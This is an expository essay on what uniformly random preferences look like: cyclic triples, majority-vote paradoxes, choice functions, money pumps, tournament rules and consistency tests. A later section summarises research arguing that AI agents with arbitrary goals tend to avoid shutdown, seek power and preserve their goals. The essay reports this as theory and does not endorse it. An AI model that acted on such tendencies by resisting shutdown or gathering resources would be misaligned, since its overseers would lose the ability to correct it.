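This shape is typical because it leaves the most comparisons open. Once every top option beats every bottom option, we can decide each pair between neighbouring layers freely, and *Onset of the Asymptotic Regime for Finite Orders* (2015) notes that these decisions are independent in a uniform random draw. With half of the options in the middle layer, there are about n²/4 free pairs, the largest number possible, so there are about 2^(n²/4) partial orders of this shape. In a long ranking, by contrast, transitivity settles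 most of the pairs. How the other options are split between top and bottom doesn't change the number of free pairs, but there are more ways to split them about equally than unequally.

The theorem concerns the limit as the number of options grows, so the figures for 100 options are only a guide. Short lists behave differently. For example, with three options, 6 of the 19 partial orders are complete rankings.

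### Majority votes

Suppose that each member of a committee with an odd number of voters ranks the options in an order drawn at random from all n! possible orders, and that the committee prefers x to y if most of its members do. The committee's preferences can be incoherent even though each voter's are coherent. For example, if one voter ranks the options a, b, c, another b, c, a and a third c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c and two prefer c to a.

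For small committees, Maassen and Bezembinder give the exact chance that one option beats all the others in majority votes. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives the limits for large committees.

| Options | 3 voters | 5 voters | Very many voters | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 91.2% | 75% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 86.1% | 82.5% | 50% |
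| 5 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 74.9% | 31.3% |
| 7 | 76.1% | 70.4% | 63.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 2.0% |

With three options and many voters, there is no majority winner 8.8% of the time, compared with 25% when a separate coin toss decides each pair. The rates differ because the results for pairs that share an option are correlated, even with many voters, although each pair taken alone is a coin toss.

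A ballot scores +1 if it ranks a above b and −1 if it ranks a below b, and the comparison of a and c is scored the same way. The product of the two scores is +1 on the four orders that put a first or last and −1 on the two that put a in the middle, so its average is 1/3. This average is the covariance of the two comparisons. The majority margins, which are sums of these scores over all ballots, have the same correlations and approach a joint normal distribution as the number of ballots grows.

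In a cycle, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, and the correlation makes this combination less likely. In the limit, each of the six consistent orders has a 15.2% chance and each of the two cycles has a 4.4% chance. With coin tosses, each of the eight has a 12.5% chance. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that, for any number of options, a tournament is more likely to arise from such an election if the sum of its squared scores is larger, or equivalently if it has fewer cyclic triples. The conjecture holds for up to five options.

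We can also describe the limit by giving each option a random strength and making each majority margin the difference between two strengths plus an independent error. If the strengths and errors are all normal with variance 1/3, each margin has variance 1, and two margins that compare the same option with different rivals have covariance 1/3. A normal distribution depends only on its averages and covariances, so these margins have the same distribution as those of a very large electorate. The electorate therefore behaves as if it ranked the options by strength but made errors when applying the ranking.

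As options are added, the chance that a given triple is cyclic stays at 8.8%, so the number of cyclic triples grows with the cube of n, as it does for coin tosses. The average coefficient of consistence falls from 0.91 for three options but levels off at about 0.65, whereas for coin tosses it falls to 0. A ranking by strength contradicts each majority preference with probability 19.6%. For large n, no other order does noticeably better, so the share of preferences that the committee would have to reverse approaches 19.6%, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

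A clear best option still becomes rare as options are added. Maassen and Bezembinder's formula implies that even with three voters, the chance of a majority winner falls to zero as the number of options grows. The top cycle is the smallest group of options that all beat every option outside it. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) reports Bell's 1981 result that with many voters and many options, the top cycle almost always includes every option. A large committee can therefore be much more coherent than a coin tosser on the average triple and still have no option it prefers to all the others.

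### Choices from menus

Economists often start from what an agent picks instead of what it prefers. A choice function specifies one pick from every menu, meaning any non-empty set of the options. In a uniform random choice function, the agent is equally likely to pick each option in a menu, independently of its picks from other menus.

The picks from two-option menus form a uniform random tournament, so cycles are as likely for this agent as in the earlier model. The agent can also be inconsistent in its picks from larger menus. With three options, the picks from the three pairs form a consistent order with probability 3/4, and the pick from the full menu is then the top of that order with probability 1/3, so one ordering explains every pick with probability 1/4. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) calculates the share for up to six options.

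| Options | Choice functions | Share that one ordering explains | Share of tournaments without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 20,736 | 0.12% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^−10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^−26 | 2.2% |

These shares show only whether an agent is perfectly consistent. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) measures how inconsistent an agent is by letting it use different orderings for different menus and counting the fewest orderings that explain all its picks. In one of the paper's examples, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two orderings explain these picks, and the diner may switch because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. An agent who always picks the second-best option needs about log₂ n orderings,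 which is 10 for 1,024 options.

No agent needs more than n−1 orderings. Let b be an option that the agent does not pick from the full menu. For every other option x, take an ordering with x first and b second. If the agent picks x from a menu, the ordering for x explains the choice. If the agent picks b, some option is missing from the menu, and the ordering for that missing option ranks b above everything else on the menu.

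Kalai and colleagues prove that almost all choice functions on many options need this maximum. Suppose that n−2 orderings or fewer were enough. We can arrange that no two of them have the same option on top, which leaves at least two options that are never on top. We can call these a and b, named so that at most half of the orderings rank a above b. The agent can never pick a from a menu that contains a, b and the top option of every ordering in this group, because each ordering in the group ranks its own top option above a, and every other ordering ranks b above a. There are at least 2^((n−2)/2) such menus, and an agent who picks at random is very unlikely to avoid a in all of them.

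The argument gives no information about lists of up to 19 options, because its bound on the probability is above 1 for them. With 20 options, the bound implies that fewer than 0.2% of choice functions need fewer than 19 orderings. On this measure, random choices become almost as incoherent as possible, just as random tournaments do when we count cyclic triples.

Looser theories of choice also fit very few random choices when there are many options. Giarlotta and colleagues examine thirteen models, including one in which the agent overlooks some options and picks the best of those it notices. With four options, this limited-attention model fits 37.5% of all choice functions. But if it fits an agent's picks from a list, it also fits the picks from any part of that list. A list of 16 options contains 20 groups of four in which no two groups share more than one option. Random picks within these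 groups are independent, so the model fits the picks from the whole list with probability at most 0.375^20, or about three in a billion. By the same argument, the share of choice functions that a theory fits tends to zero as the list grows, provided the theory carries over to shorter lists and rules out at least one choice function.

### A true order with errors

Saile and Suksompong point out that a uniform distribution is often unrealistic, because strong teams tend to beat weak ones and candidates with wide support tend to win. The simplest alternative is the Condorcet model described earlier. Let p now be the chance of a mistake, meaning a comparison that contradicts the true order, and assume p is below 1/2.

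As before, the average share of cyclic triples is p(1−p), or 9% at an error rate of 10%, however many options there are.

With an error rate of p, the true order contradicts a share p of the preferences on average. The closest order contradicts fewer because it can fit some of the mistakes, but as options are added, this difference becomes a smaller share of all pairs. The share of preferences that must be reversed therefore rises towards p. At an error rate of 10%, it is 3% with three options and approaches 10% in long lists.

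Although the share of reversals rises, the true order becomes easier to recover. Suppose another order differs from the true one on d pairs. It can contradict as few preferences as the true order only if the agent made mistakes on at least half of those pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−2d(1/2 − p)²). Even with n! possible orders, the chance that any order differing on d pairs contradicts so few preferences is tiny once d is somewhat larger than ln(n!)/(2(1/2 − p)²). This threshold grows about as fast as n ln n, while the number of pairs grows as n². With 10,000 options and a 10% error rate, the order that contradicts the fewest preferences almost certainly agrees with the true order on more than 99% of pairs.

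Confusion probably still grows. Mistakes should produce cycles of three neighbours at a roughly steady rate along the closest order, and we can rotate each cycle as before. The number of closest orders should therefore grow exponentially with n, though this argument is only heuristic. These orders would differ mainly in small local details.

The top cycle is far more sensitive to mistakes. Łuczak and colleagues proved in 1996 that it almost always contains every option if p is much larger than 1/n, meaning that np grows without limit. If p = c/n for a constant c, the chance that it contains every option approaches (1 − e^(−c))². This is because, in the limit, the top cycle contains every option unless the truly best option wins all its n−1 comparisons or the truly worst option loses all of its comparisons. Each of these events has probability (1 − c/n)^(n−1), which approaches e^(−c). In the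 first case the best option forms the top cycle alone, and in the second the worst option is outside it.

For c = 3, the chance is about 90%. This value of c means an error rate of 3% with 100 options and 0.03% with 10,000. So an agent who gets 99.97% of its comparisons right can have a cycle that runs through all 10,000 options. From the top cycle alone, we could not distinguish this agent from one who tosses a coin for every pair.

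Saile and Suksompong prove that the top cycle almost always contains every option as long as the pairs are independent and neither side's chance of winning any pair falls below some p much larger than 1/n. The result doesn't require a true order or equal error rates, so a weak option may even be the favourite against a particular strong one.

### The objection to uniform distributions

According to the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The usual objection is that the result depends on how we list the possibilities. With just two options, the chance that the agent strictly prefers one to the other is 1 if all tournaments are equally likely, 1/2 if all preference relations are, and 2/3 if all rankings with ties are. Ignorance about the agent does not tell us which list to use. With more options,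 the choice of list also affects how likely the agent is to have any cycles, so ignorance alone cannot establish that random preferences are incoherent.

Voting theorists usually assume that every voter's ranking is drawn uniformly, an assumption known as impartial culture. It has drawn much criticism over the decades, but Xia, in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, knows of no widely accepted replacement. Xia analyzes a worst case instead of choosing a single distribution. An adversary picks the voters' true preferences to make a paradox as likely as possible, and random noise then turns them into the rankings that the voters report. For a fixed number of options, the chance of a majority cycle in this worst case either falls exponentially as voters are added or does not fall to zero, depending on the kind of noise.

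A uniform model can be useful even if nobody believes it describes real agents. Giarlotta and colleagues measure how much a theory rules out by the share of choice functions it fits. Only one in 864 choice functions on four options can be explained by a single ordering. If a single ordering explains all of an actual agent's picks, the theory that the agent chooses by one ordering has passed a severe test.

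This reply works only if the list of possibilities matches the answers the agent could have given. If a questionnaire asks about every pair and requires a strict answer each time, every tournament is a possible set of answers, so counting tournaments makes sense. If it allows "no preference", the list has to include ties. Giarlotta and colleagues add that observers rarely see an agent's picks from every possible menu, so the share should be calculated from the partial records that experiments produce.

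## What would an agent with uniformly random preferences do?

Suppose an agent holds one of 100 options, and someone keeps offering it others at random in exchange. The agent swaps whenever it prefers the new option. If its preferences form a consistent order, each swap moves it up its ranking. From a random starting point, it reaches its top option after about four swaps on average and then refuses every other offer. An agent with a uniform random tournament almost certainly never stops trading. It prefers about half of the other options to whatever it holds, so it keeps accepting nearly half of all offers.

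### Options that nothing beats

The agent can settle on an option only if it strictly prefers no other option to it. In a tournament, such an option must win all its comparisons, and the probability that one exists is n/2^(n−1), as calculated earlier.

An agent with a uniform random relation has more options at which it can stop, because a neutral pair gives it no reason to swap. Each of the other n−1 options is strictly preferred to a given option x with probability 1/4, independently of the rest. So x is unbeaten with probability (3/4)^(n−1), and the average number of unbeaten options is n(3/4)^(n−1). Going from n options to n+1 multiplies this average by (3/4)(n+1)/n, so the average rises up to three options, is the same for four, and falls after that.

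The average can exceed 1 because several options can be unbeaten at once. All the options in a given set of k are unbeaten if the k(k−1)/2 pairs within the set are all neutral and the agent doesn't prefer the outsider in any of the k(n−k) pairs of one member and one outsider. The probability of this is (1/2)^(k(k−1)/2) × (3/4)^(k(n−k)). Applying inclusion–exclusion to these probabilities gives the chance that at least one option is unbeaten.

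| Options | Tournament: one option beats all others | Relation: average number unbeaten | Relation: at least one unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.69 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.69 | 93.4% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 1.58 | 89.1% |
| 7 | 10.9% | 1.25 | 77.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.75 | 55.8% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.08 | 8.2% |

With ten options, the agent with gaps and ties has an option it can stop at more than half the time, meaning one to which it prefers no other. But on average, it prefers such an option to only three of the other nine and is neutral between it and the remaining six.

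### Where a trader can lead the agent

When no option beats all the others, the natural fallback is the top cycle, whose members beat everything outside it. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) equivalently defines the top cycle as the set of options from which a chain of arrows leads to every other option.

Moon and Moser found a recursion for P(n), the chance that the top cycle of a uniform random tournament contains all n options. Suppose it contains only j of them. Those j options must beat the other n−j, which takes j(n−j) coin flips, and they must not themselves split into an upper and a lower group, which has probability P(j). If C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose the j options, then

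P(n) = 1 − Σ C(n, j) · P(j) / 2^(j(n−j)), with j running from 1 to n−1.

| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle contains all of them | 25% | 37.5% | 53.1% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.2% | 96.2% |

The term for j = 1 is n/2^(n−1), the chance of a single best option, and the term for j = n−1 covers a single worst option. With ten options, these two terms make up 3.77 of the missing 3.84 percentage points. A large random tournament therefore rarely divides into good options and bad ones, and when it does, it almost always has one clear winner or one clear loser.

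If the top cycle contains every option, a trader can lead the agent from any option to any other through swaps that it prefers at every step. The route is usually short. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, and the trader wants to move it from x to y. To do this in two swaps, the trader needs a third option z that the agent prefers to x but likes less than y. Each of the other n−2 options qualifies with probability 1/4, so none does with probability (3/4)^(n−2). Across all n(n−1)/2 pairs, the average number for which two swaps are not enough is therefore n(n−1)/2 × (3/4)^(n−2). That is 4.5 for ten options, 0.14 for thirty and about 0.001 for fifty. With fifty options, it is nearly certain that two swaps are enough to take the agent from any option to any other.

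### The money pump

The drinker from the first section prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. She starts with a cup of tea. A trader offers her water for the tea and a penny, then coffee for the water and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny. If each swap is worth a penny to her, she accepts all three offers and ends up with tea again, three pennies poorer. The trader can then repeat the offers. According to the money-pump argument, this shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, since they lead an agent to give something up for nothing.

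The random models alone don't imply that an agent would pay for an option it prefers. They specify which of two options the agent prefers but not how strongly, so the argument must also assume that small sums of money never reverse a preference.

Foresight helps her in some cases. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the trading. She can work backwards from the last offer, where she would trade her coffee for tea. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with tea instead of water, and she prefers water, so she would refuse it. The first offer is then a choice between tea and water, and she accepts. The pump fails because she pays only one penny and gets a drink she likes better than the one she had.

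A more persistent trader can still take her money. Suppose that in each of three rounds the trader offers her the drink she prefers to the one she is holding, even if she has refused it before. She will accept in the last round. In the second round, refusing therefore leads to one more swap and accepting leads to two. Whatever she is holding, she prefers the drink she would get after two swaps to the one she would get after one, so she accepts. In the first round, refusing would eventually leave her with coffee and accepting will leave her with tea, which she prefers, so she accepts then too. She ends up paying three pennies for the tea she started with, even though she foresaw every trade.

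Philosophers call working backwards sophisticated choice. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* contrasts it with resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan at the outset and sticks to it even when a later step no longer looks best. The drinker's plans lead to tea, to water less a penny, to coffee less two pennies, or to tea less three pennies. She has no best plan, because her preferences among the first three outcomes form a cycle. But she can rule out the fourth plan, since never trading gives her the same drink without losing any money. A resolute drinker need not be pumped, although her preferences don't determine which of the other plans she follows.

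She could also judge each trade as it comes and refuse any drink worse than one she has already given up. She would then swap her tea for water but turn down the coffee, because she gave up tea and prefers tea to coffee. The rule also protects someone who can't compare x with y or y with z, and who might otherwise trade x for y and then y for z while strictly preferring x to z. In a uniform random relation, each third option y allows such a sequence between a given strict pair x and z with probability 1/4. The drawback of the rule is that the drinker keeps her water even though she prefers coffee, so her choices depend on what she used to hold.

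Another reply is that the three preferences don't apply to these trades. The drinker prefers water to tea when those are the only drinks. Once she knows that all three will be offered, she arguably faces a menu of three, and pairwise preferences don't determine her choice from it. The diner who switches to steak when frog's legs are available has sensible reasons for letting the menu matter. But if every change of menu creates new options, so that tea with coffee on offer is a different option from tea without it, then no set of choices can contain a cycle, and knowing an agent's preferences no longer helps predict what it will choose from a new menu.

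I think these replies show how the agent can avoid losing money. They don't show that its pairwise preferences are enough to guide its behaviour, since each reply also needs a list of future offers, a memory of past ones, or a rule for choosing from larger menus.

### Rules for choosing from a larger menu

Voting theorists have worked on such rules for decades, because majority votes can produce the same cycles. Their rules take a tournament and return the set of "best" options, but most of the better-known ones exclude nothing when the tournament is large and random.

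| Rule | Options it selects | Share kept in large random tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | those with a chain of arrows to every other option | all |
| Uncovered set | those with a chain of at most two arrows to every other option | all |
| Banks set | those that head a consistently ordered set which no further option can join | all |
| Minimal covering set | the smallest set that "covers" every outside option | all |
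| Bipartisan set | those that a careful player would use in a certain game | about half |
| Copeland set | those with the most wins | almost always just one |

The result for the uncovered set follows from the trader's calculation, since in large random tournaments every option leads to every other in two steps. Fey proves the stronger result for the Banks set in *Choosing from a Large Tournament*. Any option x beats about half of the others, and these include many separate consistently ordered sets of about log₂ n options each. x is in the Banks set if, for at least one of these sets, no option that beats x also beats every member of the set. About n/2 options beat x, and each beats every member of a given set with a probability of order 1/n, so the probability that a given set meets this condition does not shrink as n grows. The number of separate sets grows like n/log n, so the chance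 that they all fail soon becomes negligible, even added up over all n options.

The minimal covering set is based on the covering relation: x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Fey conjectured that this set, too, would include every option, and Scott and Fey (2010) proved it in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*.

The bipartisan set does better. Suppose two players each name an option, and the player whose option beats the other's wins a point. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with the same probabilities, and the bipartisan set contains the options they name with positive probability. In a cyclic triple they name each option a third of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors. Scott and Fey report Fisher and Reeves's formula for the set's size in a uniform random tournament. The set contains k options with probability C(n,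 k)/2^(n−1) if k is odd, and never contains an even number. For k = 1 this is n/2^(n−1), the chance that there is a best option. With ten options the set has five members 49% of the time, and three or seven 23% of the time each. The average size is n/2 for any number of options, so an agent with 100 options would be left with about 50.

Counting wins narrows the field most. As Malinovsky and Moon prove in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (2022), the chance that a single option has the most wins tends to 1. Richard Epstein had stated this without proof in a book on gambling in 1967. Convergence is slow and uneven at first: the chance is 50% for four options, 58.6% for five, 62.7% for six, 58.1% for seven and 59.7% for eight. (Epstein's figure for eight was wrong.)

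However, Fey points out that a unique winner's lead over the runner-up becomes negligible as a share of n as n grows. With 100 options, the top option wins about 62 of its 99 comparisons, and the next one about 60. Coin flips produced both scores, so the agent's choice would rest on a chance difference of about two flips.

*Slater's rule*, which selects the options that head a closest order, also returns few options. So does Markov's rule, which picks the option the agent would hold most often if repeatedly offered random swaps. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) notes that the known rules with small choice sets fail two consistency conditions. One of these, stability, requires roughly that a set is chosen from each of two menus exactly when it is chosen from the two combined. Choosing the options with the most wins can violate stability even with four options. If a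 beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a, then a and b tie with two wins each. Without d, which was not chosen, a wins outright.

Even rules with good properties can select entirely different options. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) constructs a tournament of 36 options in which every option belongs to exactly one of the two sets. This is very unlikely in a large random tournament, because the Banks set almost always contains every option.

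Brill and colleagues grade the options that a rule selects instead of looking for another rule. An option's margin of victory is the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to remove it from the chosen set. Computing it takes polynomial time for the top cycle and the uncovered set but is NP-hard for the Banks set.

Saile and Suksompong extend their result on unfair coins from the top cycle to the uncovered set, but the extension requires every option's chance of winning each pair to be much larger than √(ln n/n), which is about 3% for 10,000 options.

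### Coherent agents with random goals

An agent with random preferences can still be coherent if it ranks options by randomly drawn utilities. It picks each option from a fixed menu of n with probability 1/n. An agent whose preferences form a uniform random tournament also picks each option with probability 1/n, if its choice rule treats all options alike and breaks ties at random. Observing one choice from one menu is therefore not enough to distinguish the two agents.

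In a sequence of choices, an agent with random preferences can be more likely to choose one option than another. In an example of Gallow's, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, and so on through a list of prizes. Suppose there are ten prizes and nobody knows which one the agent wants. A coherent agent with random utilities takes the first prize only if it is the best of the ten, so it waits with probability 90%.

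If the agent with a random tournament reasons backwards, it waits with probability 50%, however long the list is. Its preferences among the last nine prizes determine which one it would get by waiting, and a separate coin flip determines whether it prefers that prize to the first. It takes the first prize half the time and the second a quarter of the time, while the coherent agent takes each a tenth of the time. If it instead chose one plan at the start, by a rule that treats all the prizes alike, and stuck to it, it would wait 90% of the time, as the coherent agent does. When an agent reasons backwards, coherent preferences make it more likely to wait because it takes the first prize only if that prize beats all nine others.

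In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this pull as a theorem. They asked whether an AI system with unknown goals would tend to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that maximizes total reward after discounting later rewards by a fixed factor per step.

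Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in one of three states. One action leads to shutdown, and another leads to a choice between the other two states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the other action is optimal in four. These counts are the same for any three different rewards. With a thousand final states, shutdown would be optimal for one assignment in a thousand.

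The general argument pairs up reward functions. Suppose that the possibilities after going right contain a copy of those after going left, and that the agent can't reach either set by another route. Then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so going right is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as going left. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. For most reward functions it is therefore optimal in the long run not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

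Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the best result the agent can obtain from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. This measure leaves out the reward of the state itself and is rescaled for the discount. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

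More power does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the state it leads to is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions that way. It also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes.

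### Random desires without a bias towards survival

Gallow asks a similar question and reaches a more cautious answer. His agent assigns a value to each complete way the world could turn out. Gallow draws these values independently at random, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average for every world. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected value.

Either of two acts is equally likely to be the better one, as in a uniform random tournament. Gallow proves that with n acts, each is chosen with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is the chance that a given option beats all others in such a tournament. This is only a lower bound for Gallow's agent because, as with random utilities, an act that is better than one rival is more likely to be better than the next. With four acts, the bound is 12.5%, but the average probability of being chosen must be 25% because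 a coherent agent always has a best act.

One of the three biases Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with a certain result varies as much as a single draw. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average of several draws, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less likely to be the highest or lowest. If the draws are normally distributed, and one act has a certain result while two others each have two equally likely results, the agent chooses the certain act 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7% of the time.

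The agent is also more likely than not to keep its present desires. Suppose that it could pick either a or b if it kept them, but would certainly pick a if it altered them. It keeps its desires if it prefers the better of the two worlds it could reach by keeping them to the one it would reach by altering them. With identically distributed draws, this has probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality nevertheless does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

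The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, as in the game with prizes. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on the direction of this bias, but they differ on what the agent can care about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a final state is worth the same however the agent got there. Gallow calls such problems "small world" decisions and prefers "grand world" ones, in which the agent may also care which act led to the result.

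Suppose that going left leads to prize a, and going right leads to a choice between a and b. If only the prize matters, going right is never worse, and it is strictly better half the time, when the agent prefers b to a. In a grand world, a on the left and a on the right are separate worlds with independent values. The agent then goes left only if a on the left has the highest of the three values, which happens a third of the time. An agent that cares very slightly about the route would go left a quarter of the time, when it prefers a to b and likes the left-hand route better.

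Gallow uses grand worlds because real agents may care about how they get what they want. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to take time off to gather resources. But if values are independent, knowing how much an agent likes a prize doesn't help us predict how much it would like the same prize reached by another route, and few recognisable goals are like that.

The difference matters more when survival is at stake. In Turner's theorem about long-run averages, death is one final state among many, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, and he concludes that, other things equal, an agent with random desires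 is much more likely to play. A bias towards having more choices can therefore make an agent more likely to risk death. It can also conflict with the bias towards certainty, since a plan with many later steps usually leaves more to chance. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two biases would be stronger in such a decision.

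## How is random preference used as a baseline for real choices?

Suppose a woman compares seven drinks two at a time, and her 21 answers contain two cyclic triples. To judge whether she is consistent, we need to know how many cyclic triples someone without any preferences would have produced. Kendall and Babington Smith meant their count of these triples to test a judge's reliability against fair coin tosses. Tossing a coin for each pair of drinks would give 8.75 cyclic triples on average, compared with her two. The maximum for seven options is 14, so her coefficient of consistence is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86.

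To find how often coin tosses would produce choices at least as consistent as the woman's, we count the tournaments on seven options with at most two cyclic triples. There are 5,040 with none, one for each ranking. A tournament with exactly one is a ranking modified so that three neighbouring options form a cycle. The cycle can start at five places, and three rankings lead to the same tournament, which gives 5 × 5,040/3 = 8,400. Another 21,840 have two. Together these are 35,280 of the 2,097,152 possible tournaments, or 1.7%, so by the usual 5% standard we can reject the hypothesis that she was tossing coins. We could also have rejected it if she had three cyclic triples (3.3%), but not four (6.9%).

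### How many options the test needs

Someone who answers by tossing a coin will be consistent 75% of the time with three options, so consistency on three options is almost no evidence of a preference. With seven options, coin tosses are consistent 0.24% of the time. The third column of the table gives the largest number of cyclic triples for which coin tosses produce that many or fewer less than 5% of the time. The last column is for someone who follows a true order but gets one comparison in ten wrong.

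| Options | Average, coin tosses | Most that allow us to reject coin tosses | Average, true order with 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none is low enough | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2.5 | none is low enough | 0.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 8.75 | 3 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 14 | 7 | 5.04 |

With five options or fewer, nobody can pass the test, because random choices produce a perfect score at least 11.7% of the time. With six, a person fails if she makes even one mistake that creates a cycle. With seven, a person who makes mistakes in 10% of her choices scores close to the limit on average, so the test will often fail to detect that she has a preference order.

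Long lists have the opposite problem. With 100 options, the limit is about 40,140 cyclic triples, only slightly below the coin tosser's average of 40,425. Someone whose answers agree with a ranking just 55% of the time averages about 40,020, which is under the limit. Rejecting coin tosses therefore shows very little, and the size of the coefficient (about 0.04 for this person, against an average of 0.03 for coin tosses) is more informative than the test result.

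### Few cycles without a preference

A low count can also come from someone with no fixed preferences. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) studies a person who compares two lotteries by imagining one draw from each and picking the lottery with the higher draw. She makes fresh draws for every comparison and has no ranking in mind.

Among three lotteries, this procedure produces a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or 29.6%. This maximum occurs when lottery A always pays 2, lottery B pays 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1, and lottery C pays 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 5/9, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The cycle in that direction has probability 20/81 and the reverse cycle has probability 4/81, which add up to 8/27.

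Even when the lotteries are designed to produce cycles, the sampler's choices are consistent 70% of the time. If the three lotteries are identical, each comparison is a fair coin flip and the chance of a cycle is 1/4. If they pay very different amounts, cycles are rare, and her choices look like those of someone who has a fixed ranking but sometimes makes mistakes.

The cycle rate falls further if she remembers some of her draws. Suppose she compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and each time reuses the draw for the lottery carried over from the previous comparison. Only A is drawn twice. A cycle now requires the four draws, from highest to lowest, to be A's first draw, B, C and A's second draw, or the reverse. For identical lotteries, that is 2 of 24 equally likely orders, or 8.3%. This is a third of the coin tosser's rate, even though she has no reason to prefer one identical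 lottery to another.

The order of the questions matters for this person too. Rubinstein and Segal show that if a questioner who wants to avoid cycles sets the order in advance, the rate of cycles is at most 1/16 for lotteries with two possible prizes. If the questioner can also see the person's first draws before choosing the next question, he can prevent cycles altogether. They conclude that a small number of cycles does not prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes.

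This defence of a low count weakens on long lists. A sampler who compares many identical lotteries, with fresh draws each time, produces a uniform random tournament, which almost certainly contains a cycle. But *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who shuffles the options once and answers every comparison according to that order. He never produces a cycle, however long the list, and only repeating the comparisons with a new shuffle would show that he has no opinion.

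### Random spending

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether shoppers behave consistently. Two purchases contradict each other if, each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle for less. A shopper may pass such a test because she is rational, or because the prices never made a contradiction possible.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of these tests by the share of random shoppers who fail them. He took the idea of random spending from Gary Becker, who had imagined a consumer choosing impulsively from everything she can afford.

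For example, suppose a shopper spends $12 on tea and coffee in each of two weeks. Tea costs $1 and coffee $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. Her purchases contradict each other only if she buys fewer than four teas in the first week and fewer than four coffees in the second. If she spends at random, each of these has probability 1/3, since she could buy up to 12 of the cheaper drink each week. She therefore fails with probability 1/9, so passing is weak evidence of rationality, just as finding no cycle among three options is. If she has $30 in the second week, she can't fail at all. She could then afford any of her possible first-week purchases with money left over, and she couldn't have afforded any way of spending the full $30 at first-week prices. Rising incomes cause the same difficulty in national spending data.

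Researchers who simulate random spending also have to choose what to treat as equally likely. With two goods, it's natural to pick a point on the budget line uniformly, but with many goods they have to decide whether every division of the budget is equally likely or whether the random shopper should stay close to what real people spend.

### Cycles in human choices

Experimenters who study intransitivity usually design options to provoke it. In 2018 David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna asked 100 people to choose between pairs of gambles from 11 sets of three, and presented every pair twice. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble likely to pay more would choose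 X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

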